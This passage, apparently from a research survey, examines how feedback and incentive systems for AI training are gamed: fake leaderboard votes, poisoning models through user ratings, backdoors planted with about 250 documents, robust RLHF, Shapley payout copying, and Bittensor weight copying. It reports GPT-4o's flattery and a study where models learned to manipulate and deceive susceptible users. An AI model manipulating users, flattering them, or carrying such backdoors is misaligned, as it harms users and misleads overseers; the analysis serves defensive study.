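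The site could instead discard surprising votes. Min and colleagues tried ignoring any vote for a model that past scores gave less than a 30 per cent chance of winning. The attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also discards honest votes. If one model beats another in 75 per cent of their battles, the filter deletes every new win for the weaker model and makes the stronger one look unbeatable.

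All these figures come from simulations, and neither study measured how well the defences work on the live site. Chatbot Arena's developers said in Huang and colleagues' paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, but this is only mildly reassuring because the best attacks look like ordinary voting. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) could still identify models from their answers in offline tests, using subtler patterns than the word counts a site can easily correct for.

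Openness also helps attackers. In its September 2025 policy, LMArena promises a public log of changes to its method, and it releases some of its votes so that outsiders can check the ranking. In the test with 25 models, an attacker with access to past votes gained two more places than one without it.

### From votes to models

False votes on a leaderboard change a model's behaviour only if a developer acts on them. If a developer fits a reward model to the released comparisons and uses it to train a language model, the false votes can change what the language model writes.

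Developers can also use votes just to choose between finished models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that companies may test several variants of a model before release. If a company releases the variant with the most support, false votes can make it pick the wrong one, but they cannot change how any variant behaves. A company that only advertises its rank does not use the votes to train a model or to choose one.

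### Teaching a model falsehoods through ratings

A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down may affect training more directly, but she doesn't write the answers she rates. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether she could teach a model something false. The user gets the model to state the falsehood some of the time and gives a thumbs-up when it does. If the developer trains on her ratings, the model may start to repeat the falsehood when asked ordinary questions.

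The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, a method that learns from single positive or negative ratings. Each standard training set had 2,000 examples. Ten per cent were poisoned, meaning they favoured the falsehood, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences.

The researchers first measured an upper bound by inserting questions, false answers and approving ratings directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. An ordinary user could not do this, because it requires access to the training data.

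The attack was much weaker when the attacker had only a user's powers. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the rate of false answers rose from 5 per cent to 51 or 65 per cent, depending on the version of the attack. Each question had two options, so at 51 per cent the model was choosing true and false answers about equally often. The attack worked better with fake financial news, where the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent.

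The attack mostly failed on open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. For the animal and the fake news, the model went back to its original answers even when 40 per cent of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave false answers 16 per cent of the time.

The exception was insecure code. After training with the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it that a new animal exists.

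They also repeated the invented-animal test with direct preference optimisation. They call the results comparable to those with KTO, but the reported effects were only 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open-ended ones.

### Whether a real system would accept the ratings

The attack works only if the developer trains on users' ratings, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It is easier because most people rarely rate anything. At the rate seen in Meta's chatbot, one heart per 1,000 messages, a user who rates 200 replies supplies as many ratings as ordinary users do in 200,000 messages.

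But the experiment had no filter between the user and the training data. Two hundred conversations from one account about the same obscure claim would be easy to spot. A limit on ratings per account would force the attacker to open more accounts. The developer may also combine ratings with other reward signals, some of which might penalise false statements or insecure code.

A developer who skips these precautions might not notice the damage. Zephyr's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, because the attack affected only a narrow set of answers. The results are good evidence against training on unfiltered ratings. But Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, so the results do not show that one user can plant a falsehood in a commercial chatbot.

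### The number of false examples or their share

Two hundred poisoned ratings are 10 per cent of a training set of 2,000 but only 0.02 per cent of the million examples Meta collected. Large developers face little risk from a single user if an attack's success depends on the share of ratings that are poisoned, but a larger training set offers no protection if it depends on the number.

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more. With 100 poisoned examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake financial news in 73 per cent of multiple-choice questions.

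The strongest evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

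One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the share had determined success, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present.

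Their attacker has more power than someone who only votes or rates, because he writes the poisoned examples himself. Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor, as it gradually did in a separate experiment where a trigger made the model switch from English to German.

A backdoor is also harder to counteract than false votes on a popular question, because ordinary training text never contains the trigger and so never contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Hillel and colleagues explain their own result similarly, suggesting that most ordinary feedback is unrelated to the planted claim and so does not counteract it.

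On a leaderboard, honest votes on a model dilute the false ones, so a model with more honest votes is usually harder to move up or down the ranking. The effect of false feedback therefore depends on its share of the feedback on the same subject. On a rare subject, a few false ratings can be most of the feedback.

### Training that tolerates false labels

Corruption-robust RLHF tries to limit the damage from false labels without identifying the people who supplied them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker inspects a dataset of N comparisons and can change the labels, the descriptions of the behaviour that raters compared, or both, in up to a share ε of them.

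Ordinary training fits the reward model r to all the comparisons. The robust method also chooses a set S of them to keep:

maximise, over r and S, the sum over i in S of log P(choice i | r), where S contains (1 − ε)N comparisons.

Finding the best set exactly is hard, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It fits a reward model to the comparisons it has kept, then selects again from the whole dataset the comparisons that are most probable under the new model. It stops when the fit no longer improves much. The developer then trains a cautious policy that allows for the remaining uncertainty about the rewards.

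This works only if other comparisons can show which labels are out of place. Suppose the data contain a single pair of answers, with 60 votes for A and 40 for B, and ε is 10 per cent. The method gets the best fit by dropping ten votes for B, which raises A's lead from 0.41 to 0.69. It drops those votes even if all 40 people who chose B were honest.

Mandal and colleagues prove limits on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. If the data cover all the relevant features well, the limit shrinks almost in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage, one of the limits shrinks only with the fourth root of ε when ε is small, so false labels have to become sixteen times rarer to halve it. The proofs assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong simplification for language.

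*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) keeps all the comparisons but allows for a separate error in each. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it replaces the reward gap r(A) − r(B) with r(A) − r(B) + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the bias or mistake in comparison i. The method assumes that δᵢ is zero for most comparisons. Without some limit on the errors, they could explain any set of choices, and the rewards could not be estimated from the data.

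In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study a system that requests comparisons while it learns. They assume that the attacker can falsify at most C of the m comparisons requested for each behaviour, and that the developer knows C. Their defence slightly raises each behaviour's average result, so that the system keeps trying options the attacker may have falsely made look worse. They point out that no algorithm can help if C has no limit, because the attacker can replace all the feedback.

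They tested the defence on a simulated agent that moves around an 11-by-11 grid. The agent chose the best move 97.72 per cent of the time, both with and without an attack. But their settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each combination of square and move, of which the attacker falsifies about 5 million. That is one in 1.6 million, too few to shift an ordinary average noticeably, so the test does little to show whether the defence was needed.

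All three methods rely on a limit that the developer cannot determine from the data. A developer who sets ε at 5 per cent loses Mandal and colleagues' guarantee if 10 per cent of the comparisons are false, and an attacker with enough accounts can exceed any limit. The guarantee also concerns average performance. A backdoor that affects one request in a million barely lowers the average, however badly the model behaves on that request.

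### Honest ratings that mislead

Removing false labels would not have prevented the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the ratings seem to have honestly recorded what people liked at the time. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training the update, then tested the finished model on a small number of users, partly by looking at the same kind of ratings. These users liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive user results. The user test was a poor check on the training because people who reward flattery in training are likely to reward it in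 a test too.

OpenAI has since promised to treat a model's behaviour problems as grounds for blocking its release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers who give direct feedback.

An average over all users can hide manipulation of a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering by other language models helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

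## Splitting, copying and free-riding when contributors share a reward

People who supply data or model updates often share a fixed reward, so when one contributor gets more, the others get less. A formula called the payout rule turns contributors' scores into shares of the reward. A contributor can attack it by splitting her work among several identities, submitting the same work under several names, or free-riding, which means collecting a share without doing the work.

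### Splitting and copying

One simple kind of payout rule makes each share proportional to the contributor's score raised to a power c:

share of contributor i = sᵢᶜ / Σⱼ sⱼᶜ

Suppose a contributor's work earns a score of 10, and each of her ten rivals also scores 10. Her share then depends on how she presents her work:

| What she registers | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity with a score of 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
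| Ten identities with a score of 1 each | 24% | 9.1% | 1% |
| Ten identities that each copy the score of 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a contributor's claim on the reward is her score raised to the power c, splitting the score into m equal parts multiplies her claim by m¹⁻ᶜ. She gains from splitting if c is below 1 and loses if c is above 1, so rules with c above 1, called convex, deter it. Copying the score m times multiplies her claim by m whatever c is, so a convex rule does not deter copying if copies are free.

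Convex rules also favour contributors with high scores. If rewards are proportional to squared scores, two of the eleven contributors can raise their joint share from 18 to 31 per cent by pooling their work into one identity with a score of 20. A newcomer who scores half as much as each of the others earns only a quarter as much.

The table assumes that a contributor who splits her work equally among ten identities earns a tenth of her original score with each. In practice, a tenth of the computing power may earn more than a tenth of the score. If scores are proportional to computing power raised to the power a, splitting into m identities multiplies her total claim by m¹⁻ᵃᶜ. Squaring the scores (c = 2) then deters splitting only if a is above one half. If a is 0.3, using ten identities raises her share from 9.1 to 20 per cent despite the squaring.

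### Paying for data by its marginal value

A payout rule can also account for overlap between contributions. The best-known rule of this kind is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. If contributors arrived one at a time, each could get credit for the improvement her data made to the model when she arrived. Her Shapley value is her average credit over all possible orders of arrival. These values always add up to the total improvement.

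Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, show how copying defeats this rule. In their market, shops might sell records of customer traffic to a logistics company that wants to forecast demand. The company pays for the increase in accuracy, and the market divides the money among the sellers.

Suppose sellers A and B have identical data. If the datasets arrive in random order, the first gets all the credit, so each seller has a Shapley value of one half. If A registers a duplicate, she owns two of the three identical datasets and her share rises to two thirds. With nine duplicates it rises to 91 per cent. The duplicates don't make the forecasts more accurate, so all of A's gain comes from B.

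Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this problem is general. They assume diminishing returns (a dataset adds less to a large pool than to a smaller pool within it) and that a copy adds nothing to a pool that already contains the original. Copying then never lowers a contributor's total Shapley payment. Each copy raises her payment towards what her data would be worth if nobody else had contributed, and the first copy brings the largest gain.

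In one of their examples, a contributor's data are worth 3 on their own, add 2 on average to a pool with one other contributor, and add 1 to a pool with two. Her Shapley value is the average, 2. One copy of her data raises her total to 2.33, two copies raise it to 2.5, and many copies bring it close to 3. Her total rises because the first of her copies tends to arrive earlier in the random order when there are more of them, and data that arrive earlier earn more.

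### Payments that withstand copying

Agarwal and colleagues' remedy is to reduce payments for datasets that resemble each other:

payment = Shapley value × exp(−λ × total similarity to all other datasets)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, A and B each start with ½ · e⁻¹, or 18 per cent of the revenue. A duplicate reduces A's combined payment to ⅔ · e⁻², or 9 per cent. More generally, Agarwal and colleagues show that, to make copying unprofitable, adding c extra copies must cut the payment for each copy to at most 1/(c + 1) of its former level. This formula meets that condition if λ is at least log 2, about 0.69.

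Han and colleagues instead change how the rule averages a contributor's value. The Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power, gives equal weight to every possible group of other contributors. If someone makes k copies, her total Banzhaf payment is multiplied by (k + 1)/2ᵏ. One copy makes no difference, two cut her payment by a quarter, and ten cut it by about 99 per cent. The paper also proposes a "Robust Shapley value", which puts less weight on small groups, where copies gain the most.

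A simpler rule, leave-one-out, pays each seller the accuracy that the buyer would lose without her dataset. Copies earn nothing under this rule, but neither do two honest sellers who happen to have the same data. The example with two identical datasets shows how the rules compare:

| Rule | A's share before copying | A's share with one duplicate | B's share after A copies | Total paid after A copies |
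|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50% | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity penalty, λ = 1 | 18% | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| Banzhaf value | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Robust Shapley value | 50% | 33% | 17% | 50% |

Under the rules that withstand copying, the payments do not add up to the whole revenue. Agarwal and colleagues call a rule balanced if its payments do add up, and they prove that no rule can be both balanced and robust to copying when sellers are anonymous.

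The three identical datasets show why. The market cannot tell which two belong to the same seller, so to be safe it must pay no pair more than the 50 per cent that one seller would have earned honestly. The totals for the three possible pairs would then add up to at most 150 per cent. But each dataset belongs to two pairs, so if the payments add up to 100 per cent, the pair totals must add up to 200 per cent.

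A platform therefore cannot pay out the remaining money by scaling up every payment. Under the Banzhaf value, A's 50 per cent and B's 25 would become 67 and 33, the same as under the Shapley value. Honest contributors can also earn less even when nobody copies. In Han and colleagues' example, the contributor with a Shapley value of 2 would have a Robust Shapley value of 1.5.

These rules prevent a seller from profiting by copying her own data, but she can still use copies to hurt a rival. Under the Banzhaf value, A's first duplicate leaves her own pay unchanged and halves B's. Under the similarity penalty, it halves A's pay and cuts B's by three quarters. A large seller might accept that loss to drive a smaller one out of the market.

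Sellers can also disguise copies. Han and colleagues prove that if an altered copy adds at most ε to any pool that already contains another copy, altering k + 1 copies raises their combined payment by at most (k + 1)ε. The similarity penalty is easier to evade because it compares the data themselves, and its guarantee covers only exact copies. If A could alter her duplicate so that it still predicted demand equally well but had a similarity of only 0.3 to the other two datasets, her payment would rise from 18 to 27 per cent.

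*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) considers a market in which every participant brings both data and her own prediction task. Her payoff depends on how much her own model improves and how much her data help the others. This setup fits hospitals that all want a better diagnostic model, but not a seller who only wants money.

All the Shapley-style rules also require a lot of computation. With 100 sellers there are about 10³⁰ possible groups, and each needs its own trained model. Agarwal and colleagues instead sample random orderings of the sellers. Under their theorem, 95 per cent confidence that every estimate is within one percentage point requires about 1.8 million orderings per seller. This may be feasible for a small forecasting model, but not for a large language model.

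### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet, the payment system for training language models on the Bittensor blockchain, scores each update with a single measurement that takes little compute. Copying is more attractive under Gauntlet than under the Shapley value, which would split the credit between two identical updates, because Gauntlet measures each update separately and gives both the full score. Contributors can also read each other's updates in shared online storage. Gauntlet's payments always add up to 100 per cent, so no payout formula could deter anonymous copiers by itself, and the system has to detect them.

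Training proceeds in rounds. Contributors train the current model, then upload a compressed update during a short window at the end of the round. A validator tests some of the updates on a random batch of training text, D:

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here L is the model's prediction error, θ is the current model, Δ is the update and β is the size of the trial step. An update that reduces the error earns a positive score, while a damaging one tends to earn a negative score. Lidin and colleagues make the trial step smaller than a normal training step because a single contributor's update is noisy.

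The loss score still varies a lot from round to round, and the validators in the first run could test only five contributors at a time. Gauntlet therefore ranks the contributors it tests in each round and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. It relies on this rating to guard against contributors who do poor work or too little of it. In a simulation with three contributors, one who processed twice as much text as usual soon had a clearly higher rating, while one whose model was three steps out of date quickly fell behind.

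A copied update can still earn a good rating. To catch copiers, Gauntlet assigns each contributor her own sample of text to train on in each round. The validator measures how much her update improves the model on that sample and on a random one, then adjusts a running average:

new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned text − score on random text)

The sign is +1 if the update helps more with the assigned text and −1 if it helps more with the random text, and γ sets how slowly the average changes. If an honest contributor gets +1 in 70 per cent of tests, her μ settles around 0.4. A copier's update reflects someone else's assigned text, so she gets +1 about half the time and her μ stays near zero. Gauntlet multiplies μ by the rating, so copying should earn almost nothing. Running extra identities also takes more training, because each has its own assigned text.

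The test records only which improvement was larger, not by how much, so someone who copied an update and added a little training on her own text might pass. The short upload window would make this harder. Lidin and colleagues do not report how often copiers passed, with or without extra training.

A validator also runs checks that need less compute on more contributors. It penalises anyone who misses the upload window or sends a file in the wrong format. It also compares a few parameters of each contributor's model with its own to see whether the contributor's copy is out of date. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut a contributor's score by about three quarters.

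### The squared payout and the limits on influence

Gauntlet then subtracts the lowest contributor's score from every score, squares the results and pays each contributor in proportion. Lidin and colleagues chose the square so that someone with ten graphics processors would use them to produce one strong update instead of registering ten weak contributors. As the earlier calculation showed, this works only if the final score rises fast enough with computing power, and simulating one contributor with twice the usual data is not enough to show whether it does.

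Subtracting the lowest score may also let a contributor gain by registering an extra identity. If three contributors score 10, 8 and 6, they receive 80, 20 and 0 per cent of the reward. If the second contributor adds a useless identity that scores 0, the shares become 50, 32, 18 and 0 per cent. She gains 12 percentage points because subtracting a lower minimum leaves the other scores closer in proportion. This works only if nobody else already scores close to zero, and somebody probably does in an open network.

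Gauntlet uses a different rule for influence over the model than for pay. In the first run, it combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring contributors with equal weight and ignored the rest. The squared payout makes splitting less profitable, but each extra identity that reaches the top 15 still gives an attacker another equally weighted update. An attacker who wants to steer the model may accept lower pay to hold eight of the 15 places, a majority.

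An attacker could also try to dominate the average with one enormous update. Gauntlet therefore scales every update to the same size before combining them. It then keeps only the direction of each parameter's combined change, which fixes the size of the final step. Lidin and colleagues say that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious contributors, but give no figures.

They concede that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a bad update can enter the model before the contributor's score falls. A hidden backdoor, for example, could go undetected because a random batch of text would be unlikely to contain its trigger.

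### The 1.2B run and Covenant-72B

The first Gauntlet run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. Lidin and colleagues compared it with a conventional run that used the same number of contributors and the standard amount of text per round. The two models performed almost equally well. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, both scored 51.0 per cent. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the Gauntlet model scored 71.4 per cent and the conventional one 71.9.

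The Gauntlet model may have needed more text than the conventional model to reach its results. The conventional run used 120 billion tokens (pieces of words), while Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that Gauntlet's contributors processed between 100 and 200 billion.

In the larger run, Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They tightened the copying test, giving a contributor a negative score if her update improved the model more on random text than on her own. They also scaled updates relative to the median size. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It scored lower on HellaSwag, at 80.6 against 84.3. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but it was trained on almost twice as much text.

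On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs included. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round and also rejected any that looked weak or copied. The paper does not report how many updates the system rejected for each reason.

At least 70 registered identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can change hands. But one person can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 people. The run's hardware requirement made holding several identities expensive, though not impossible.

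The two runs show that paid strangers can together train a working model. They are much weaker evidence that each defence works. Neither paper compares runs with and without the squared payout or the copying test, and neither reports a planned attack on the live system. The runs may have succeeded because the defences stopped cheats or because few people tried to cheat.

### Tuning to the test

Contributors can also do real work that raises their scores more than it improves the finished model. Gauntlet rewards an update for reducing the error immediately, so a contributor who is paid every round has a reason to prefer quick improvements even when they are not best in the long run. In ordinary training, for example, cutting the learning rate too early often reduces the error quickly but slows progress afterwards.

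Gauntlet limits some forms of tuning. The validator sets the size of the trial step, so a contributor cannot raise her score by exaggerating her update. The test text is random, so she cannot prepare for a particular batch unless she can predict it. But she can choose her own training settings, and Lidin and colleagues want contributors to compete by finding better ones.

During the first half of the 1.2B run, the model improved faster than the conventional one. Lidin and colleagues suggest that contributors processed extra text or adjusted their settings "to instantaneously improve loss", and present this as a success of the incentives. Since the two models finished level, some of the early lead may have come from short-term tuning, but other explanations are possible. Checking whether the best-paid updates still helped several hundred rounds later would be a better test.

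*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of gaming. Both distinguish welfare, which is how well the model serves its real purpose, from the metric that determines rewards. The manipulability index is the largest gain in the metric that one participant can obtain per unit of lost welfare. A trick that raises the metric by 0.2 and lowers welfare by 0.05, for instance, has a ratio of 4. The price of gaming is the welfare lost when a given fraction of participants game the metric.

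To reduce gaming, Kim and colleagues recommend mixing public tests with private ones and focusing a limited audit budget on the participants with the most room to manipulate. A simple method of choosing whom to audit is guaranteed to do at least 63 per cent as well as the best possible choice. They warn that harsh penalties can backfire by driving some participants out, which can lead others to leave too. They tested these ideas only in simplified simulations and on a small image-recognition task, so the results are little evidence of how much gaming occurs in a system like Gauntlet.

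### Paying for work instead of results

Another approach is to specify exactly what contributors must compute and check that they did it. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, also on Bittensor. It replaced a contest in which each contributor trained a whole model and whoever trained the best one received the entire reward. That payout rule is the extreme case of a convex one, with c infinitely large. Quinque and colleagues say the contest encouraged people to hoard their models instead of sharing them.

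IOTA divides one model among its contributors, so that each trains only a few layers. A validator picks a contributor at random, repeats part of her work and compares the results. Contributors don't know when a validator is checking their work. Those who pass the check earn a fixed amount for each backward pass they complete, the step that computes how the layers should change. Pay is therefore proportional to work, as when c is 1, so contributors gain nothing by splitting their work among several identities.

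This leaves contributors little room to tune their work to the test, because they pass only if their results closely match the validator's. But Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, the design also prevents contributors from improving the training method. Gauntlet allows some risk of gaming so that contributors might find better methods.

Repeating the work also takes time. A validator can follow only a few contributors at once, and each contributor's score expires after a set period. If scores last too long, bad contributors stay in the network, but if they expire too soon, honest contributors' pay becomes unstable. Simulations suggested that the system would have to synchronise several times an hour to keep the expiry period under ten hours.

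IOTA has a separate check for when contributors merge their results. It divides the parameters into sections and gives each section to a different pair of contributors, who should produce the same average. In an illustration with 50 contributors, the ten dishonest ones stood out because they disagreed with their partners.

Quinque and colleagues claim that this prevents collusion, because contributors know only their own assignments. But colluders can compare assignments, and a person with several identities already knows the assignments of each. If one person controlled ten of the 50 identities, she would control both members of 45 of the 1,225 pairs. No honest partner would check those pairs' sections, which make up 3.7 per cent of the parameters.

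Another proposal, CLASP, would bring back a measure of results. It sends training examples along random paths through the network and looks for contributors whose paths tend to produce high errors. In a toy simulation with 25 contributors, the dishonest ones were easy to find, but each was assumed to raise the error by 10 per cent, more than twice its normal variation. A free-rider who raised the error less would be harder to spot. The method also assumes that contributors in different layers do not coordinate. Quinque and colleagues left it out of the first release.

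## Scoring by stake: how validators copy and dominate

Gauntlet and IOTA both depend on validators to score contributors honestly. But evaluating contributors costs validators money, and some validators may own contributors whose pay depends on the scores. Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosts both systems, has no authority that knows the right scores, so it pays validators for agreeing with one another and gives wealthier validators more influence.

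The network consists of subnets, each devoted to one task, such as generating images or training a language model. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports 128 of them in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Contributors receive 41 per cent of a subnet's newly created tokens, validators another 41 per cent and the subnet's owner 18 per cent. A validator's influence depends on her stake, which includes her own tokens and any that others delegate to her in return for a share of her pay.

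Weighting by stake protects the network against sybils, because someone who spreads 1,000 tokens over ten accounts has the same total weight as before. The drawback is that influence depends on wealth rather than on good judgement.

### From scores to pay

The rule that combines validators' scores is called Yuma Consensus. As Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains, it works as follows:

1. Each validator gives every contributor a score. In the simplest case, her scores add up to 1.
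2. For each contributor, the network finds the consensus score. This is the highest score w such that validators with at least half the stake gave the contributor w or more. It is in effect a median in which each token has one vote.
3. The network clips every score above the consensus down to the consensus. It leaves lower scores alone.
4. It adds up each contributor's clipped scores, weighted by the validators' stakes, and pays contributors in proportion to these totals.
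5. Each validator acquires a "bond" with each contributor, equal to her share of that contributor's total. She earns this share of an amount proportional to the contributor's pay.

The bonds are averages over time, so a validator's pay responds gradually to new scores. If scores stay the same and the network applies its default penalty for high scores, the last two steps reduce to a simple formula:

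validator i's share of pay = SᵢTᵢ / Σₖ SₖTₖ

where Sᵢ is her stake and Tᵢ is the sum of her scores after clipping. Pay is proportional to stake, minus whatever she loses by scoring contributors above the consensus.

Suppose validators A, B and C score contributors X and Y:

| Validator | Stake | Scores for X and Y | Scores after clipping | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 43% |
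| B | 30% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 36% |
| C | 30% | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 21% |

Only A, with 40 per cent of the stake, gives X at least 0.6. A and B, which together hold 70 per cent, each give X at least 0.5, so X's consensus score is 0.5. Y's is also 0.5, because C, which gives Y 0.9, holds only 30 per cent of the stake. After clipping, X's total is 0.38 and Y's is 0.46, so X gets 45 per cent of the contributors' pay and Y gets 55 per cent.

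C's high score for Y costs her a lot as a validator, but she can still profit from it if she owns Y. Suppose she really agrees with A and is exaggerating to raise Y's pay. If she had reported 0.6 and 0.4, she would have earned 31 per cent of the validators' pay instead of 21, and Y would have earned 41 per cent of the contributors' pay instead of 55. The two groups share equal amounts, so the 13.5 percentage points she gains as Y's owner outweigh the 9.5 she loses as a validator.

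Clipping limited the effect of C's 0.9 for Y but didn't change her 0.1 for X. Her stake was also large enough to move both medians. In a subnet with many validators, one person usually moves the median less.

Bittensor has simulated larger networks of 512 participants, including 64 validators. The technical version of its *Yuma Consensus* reports that if validators' scores vary widely, a group with 40 per cent of the stake can gain a majority over time, provided its contributors do at least 30 per cent of the useful work. That much variation is at the upper end of what Bittensor says it typically sees. An honest majority of stake therefore does not always prevent a takeover. The network's original white paper, *BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2021), had claimed that an earlier design resisted collusion by up to half the network's weight.

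### Why copying pays

Yuma Consensus resembles output agreement, a simple rule that pays two raters when their labels match. But each subnet's scores are public so that anyone can check how it divided the pay. A validator can therefore look up the scores the others gave last time instead of guessing what they will give next.

Suppose C stops evaluating and submits the latest consensus scores, 0.5 and 0.5. If A and B score as before, none of C's scores exceeds the consensus, and she earns 31.25 per cent of the validators' pay with 30 per cent of the stake. A earns 37.5 per cent with 40 per cent of the stake, because her honest 0.6 for X is above the median. Per token staked, C earns 11 per cent more than A, before counting what A spends on evaluation. B earns as much per token as C but, like A, has to pay for evaluation.

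An honest validator's scores reflect her own random errors and opinions. The median smooths out many of these, so a copier can be closer to the consensus than the validators who produced it. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that many large copiers used to earn more per token than any single honest validator.

Copying can also increase a validator's influence. Token holders look for validators with high returns, and the tokens they delegate add to the validator's stake. Taostats' *Weight Copying* describes another reason for newcomers to copy. On some subnets, contributors ignore requests from validators with little stake, which makes honest evaluation difficult. A new validator therefore needs stake to evaluate contributors properly, but needs good returns to attract stake. Copying lets her earn those returns without evaluating contributors herself.

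If only a few validators copy, the others still supply the information. As more copy, the consensus depends on fewer real evaluations. Poor contributors can then keep their pay for longer, and good newcomers have to wait for recognition.

### Hiding scores until they are old

Bittensor's main defence against copying is commit-reveal. Validators submit encrypted scores, and the network decrypts and publishes them after a set delay, then uses them to calculate pay. A copier has to submit her own scores before she can see the current ones, so she can copy only old scores.

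Copying the last published consensus reduces a validator's pay only if the honest scores have since changed. Suppose the consensus was 0.5 for each of two contributors, X and Y, but X has improved and the honest scores are now 0.8 and 0.2. A copier with little stake reports 0.5 for both. The network clips her score for Y to 0.2, so her scores add up to 0.7 and she loses 30 per cent of her pay. If the honest scores have moved only to 0.52 and 0.48, she loses 2 per cent, and copying is still worthwhile if evaluating the contributors would cost her more than that.

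Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* makes the same point and advises subnet owners to demand continuous improvement from contributors. This advice suits a contest to build better models but not a service whose quality should be stable, such as data storage. A longer delay makes the copied scores older, but new contributors also wait longer to be recognized. Subnets remove participants who earn too little, so the owner has to protect newcomers from removal until their first scores count.

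*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), from the Opentensor Foundation, which has been closely involved in developing the network, is more cautious about the effect. It proves that honest work can beat copying when scores are hidden, but the proof considers a single round in which a coin toss determines the correct scores independently of earlier rounds. This is the best possible case for commit-reveal, because old scores don't help a copier predict the new ones.

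The paper also tests the idea on past scores and stakes from 30 subnets. The researchers added an artificial validator that held 5 per cent of each subnet's stake and always copied the latest visible consensus, then compared its pay per token with the median validator's. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay brought the copier's pay per token below the median. The shortest delay that did so ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours across these subnets. In the other ten, none of the delays tested was long enough.

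Even in the 20 successful cases, the copier had little reason to stop. She could instead delegate her tokens to an honest validator, who by default kept 18 per cent of the proceeds. Copying therefore paid better as long as it earned more than 82 per cent of the median rate, which it did in all 30 subnets. In five of the subnets where the delay worked well, she still earned about 95 per cent of the median rate. She would probably lose the tokens that others had delegated to her because of the delay, but she could keep copying with her own.

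Opentensor also tried to increase the copier's losses by changing how quickly the bonds respond to new scores. In a small simulation in its paper *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), this cut a copier's pay by about a quarter after one contributor's quality changed sharply. After a smaller change in quality, it cut her pay by 6 per cent at first but helped her from the eighth round onwards. On past data, it shortened the delay needed to make copying unattractive in eight subnets, including two where the delay fell from 15 tempos to 7 (a tempo is 1.2 hours). The published results leave out subnets where copying stayed attractive even with both methods combined.

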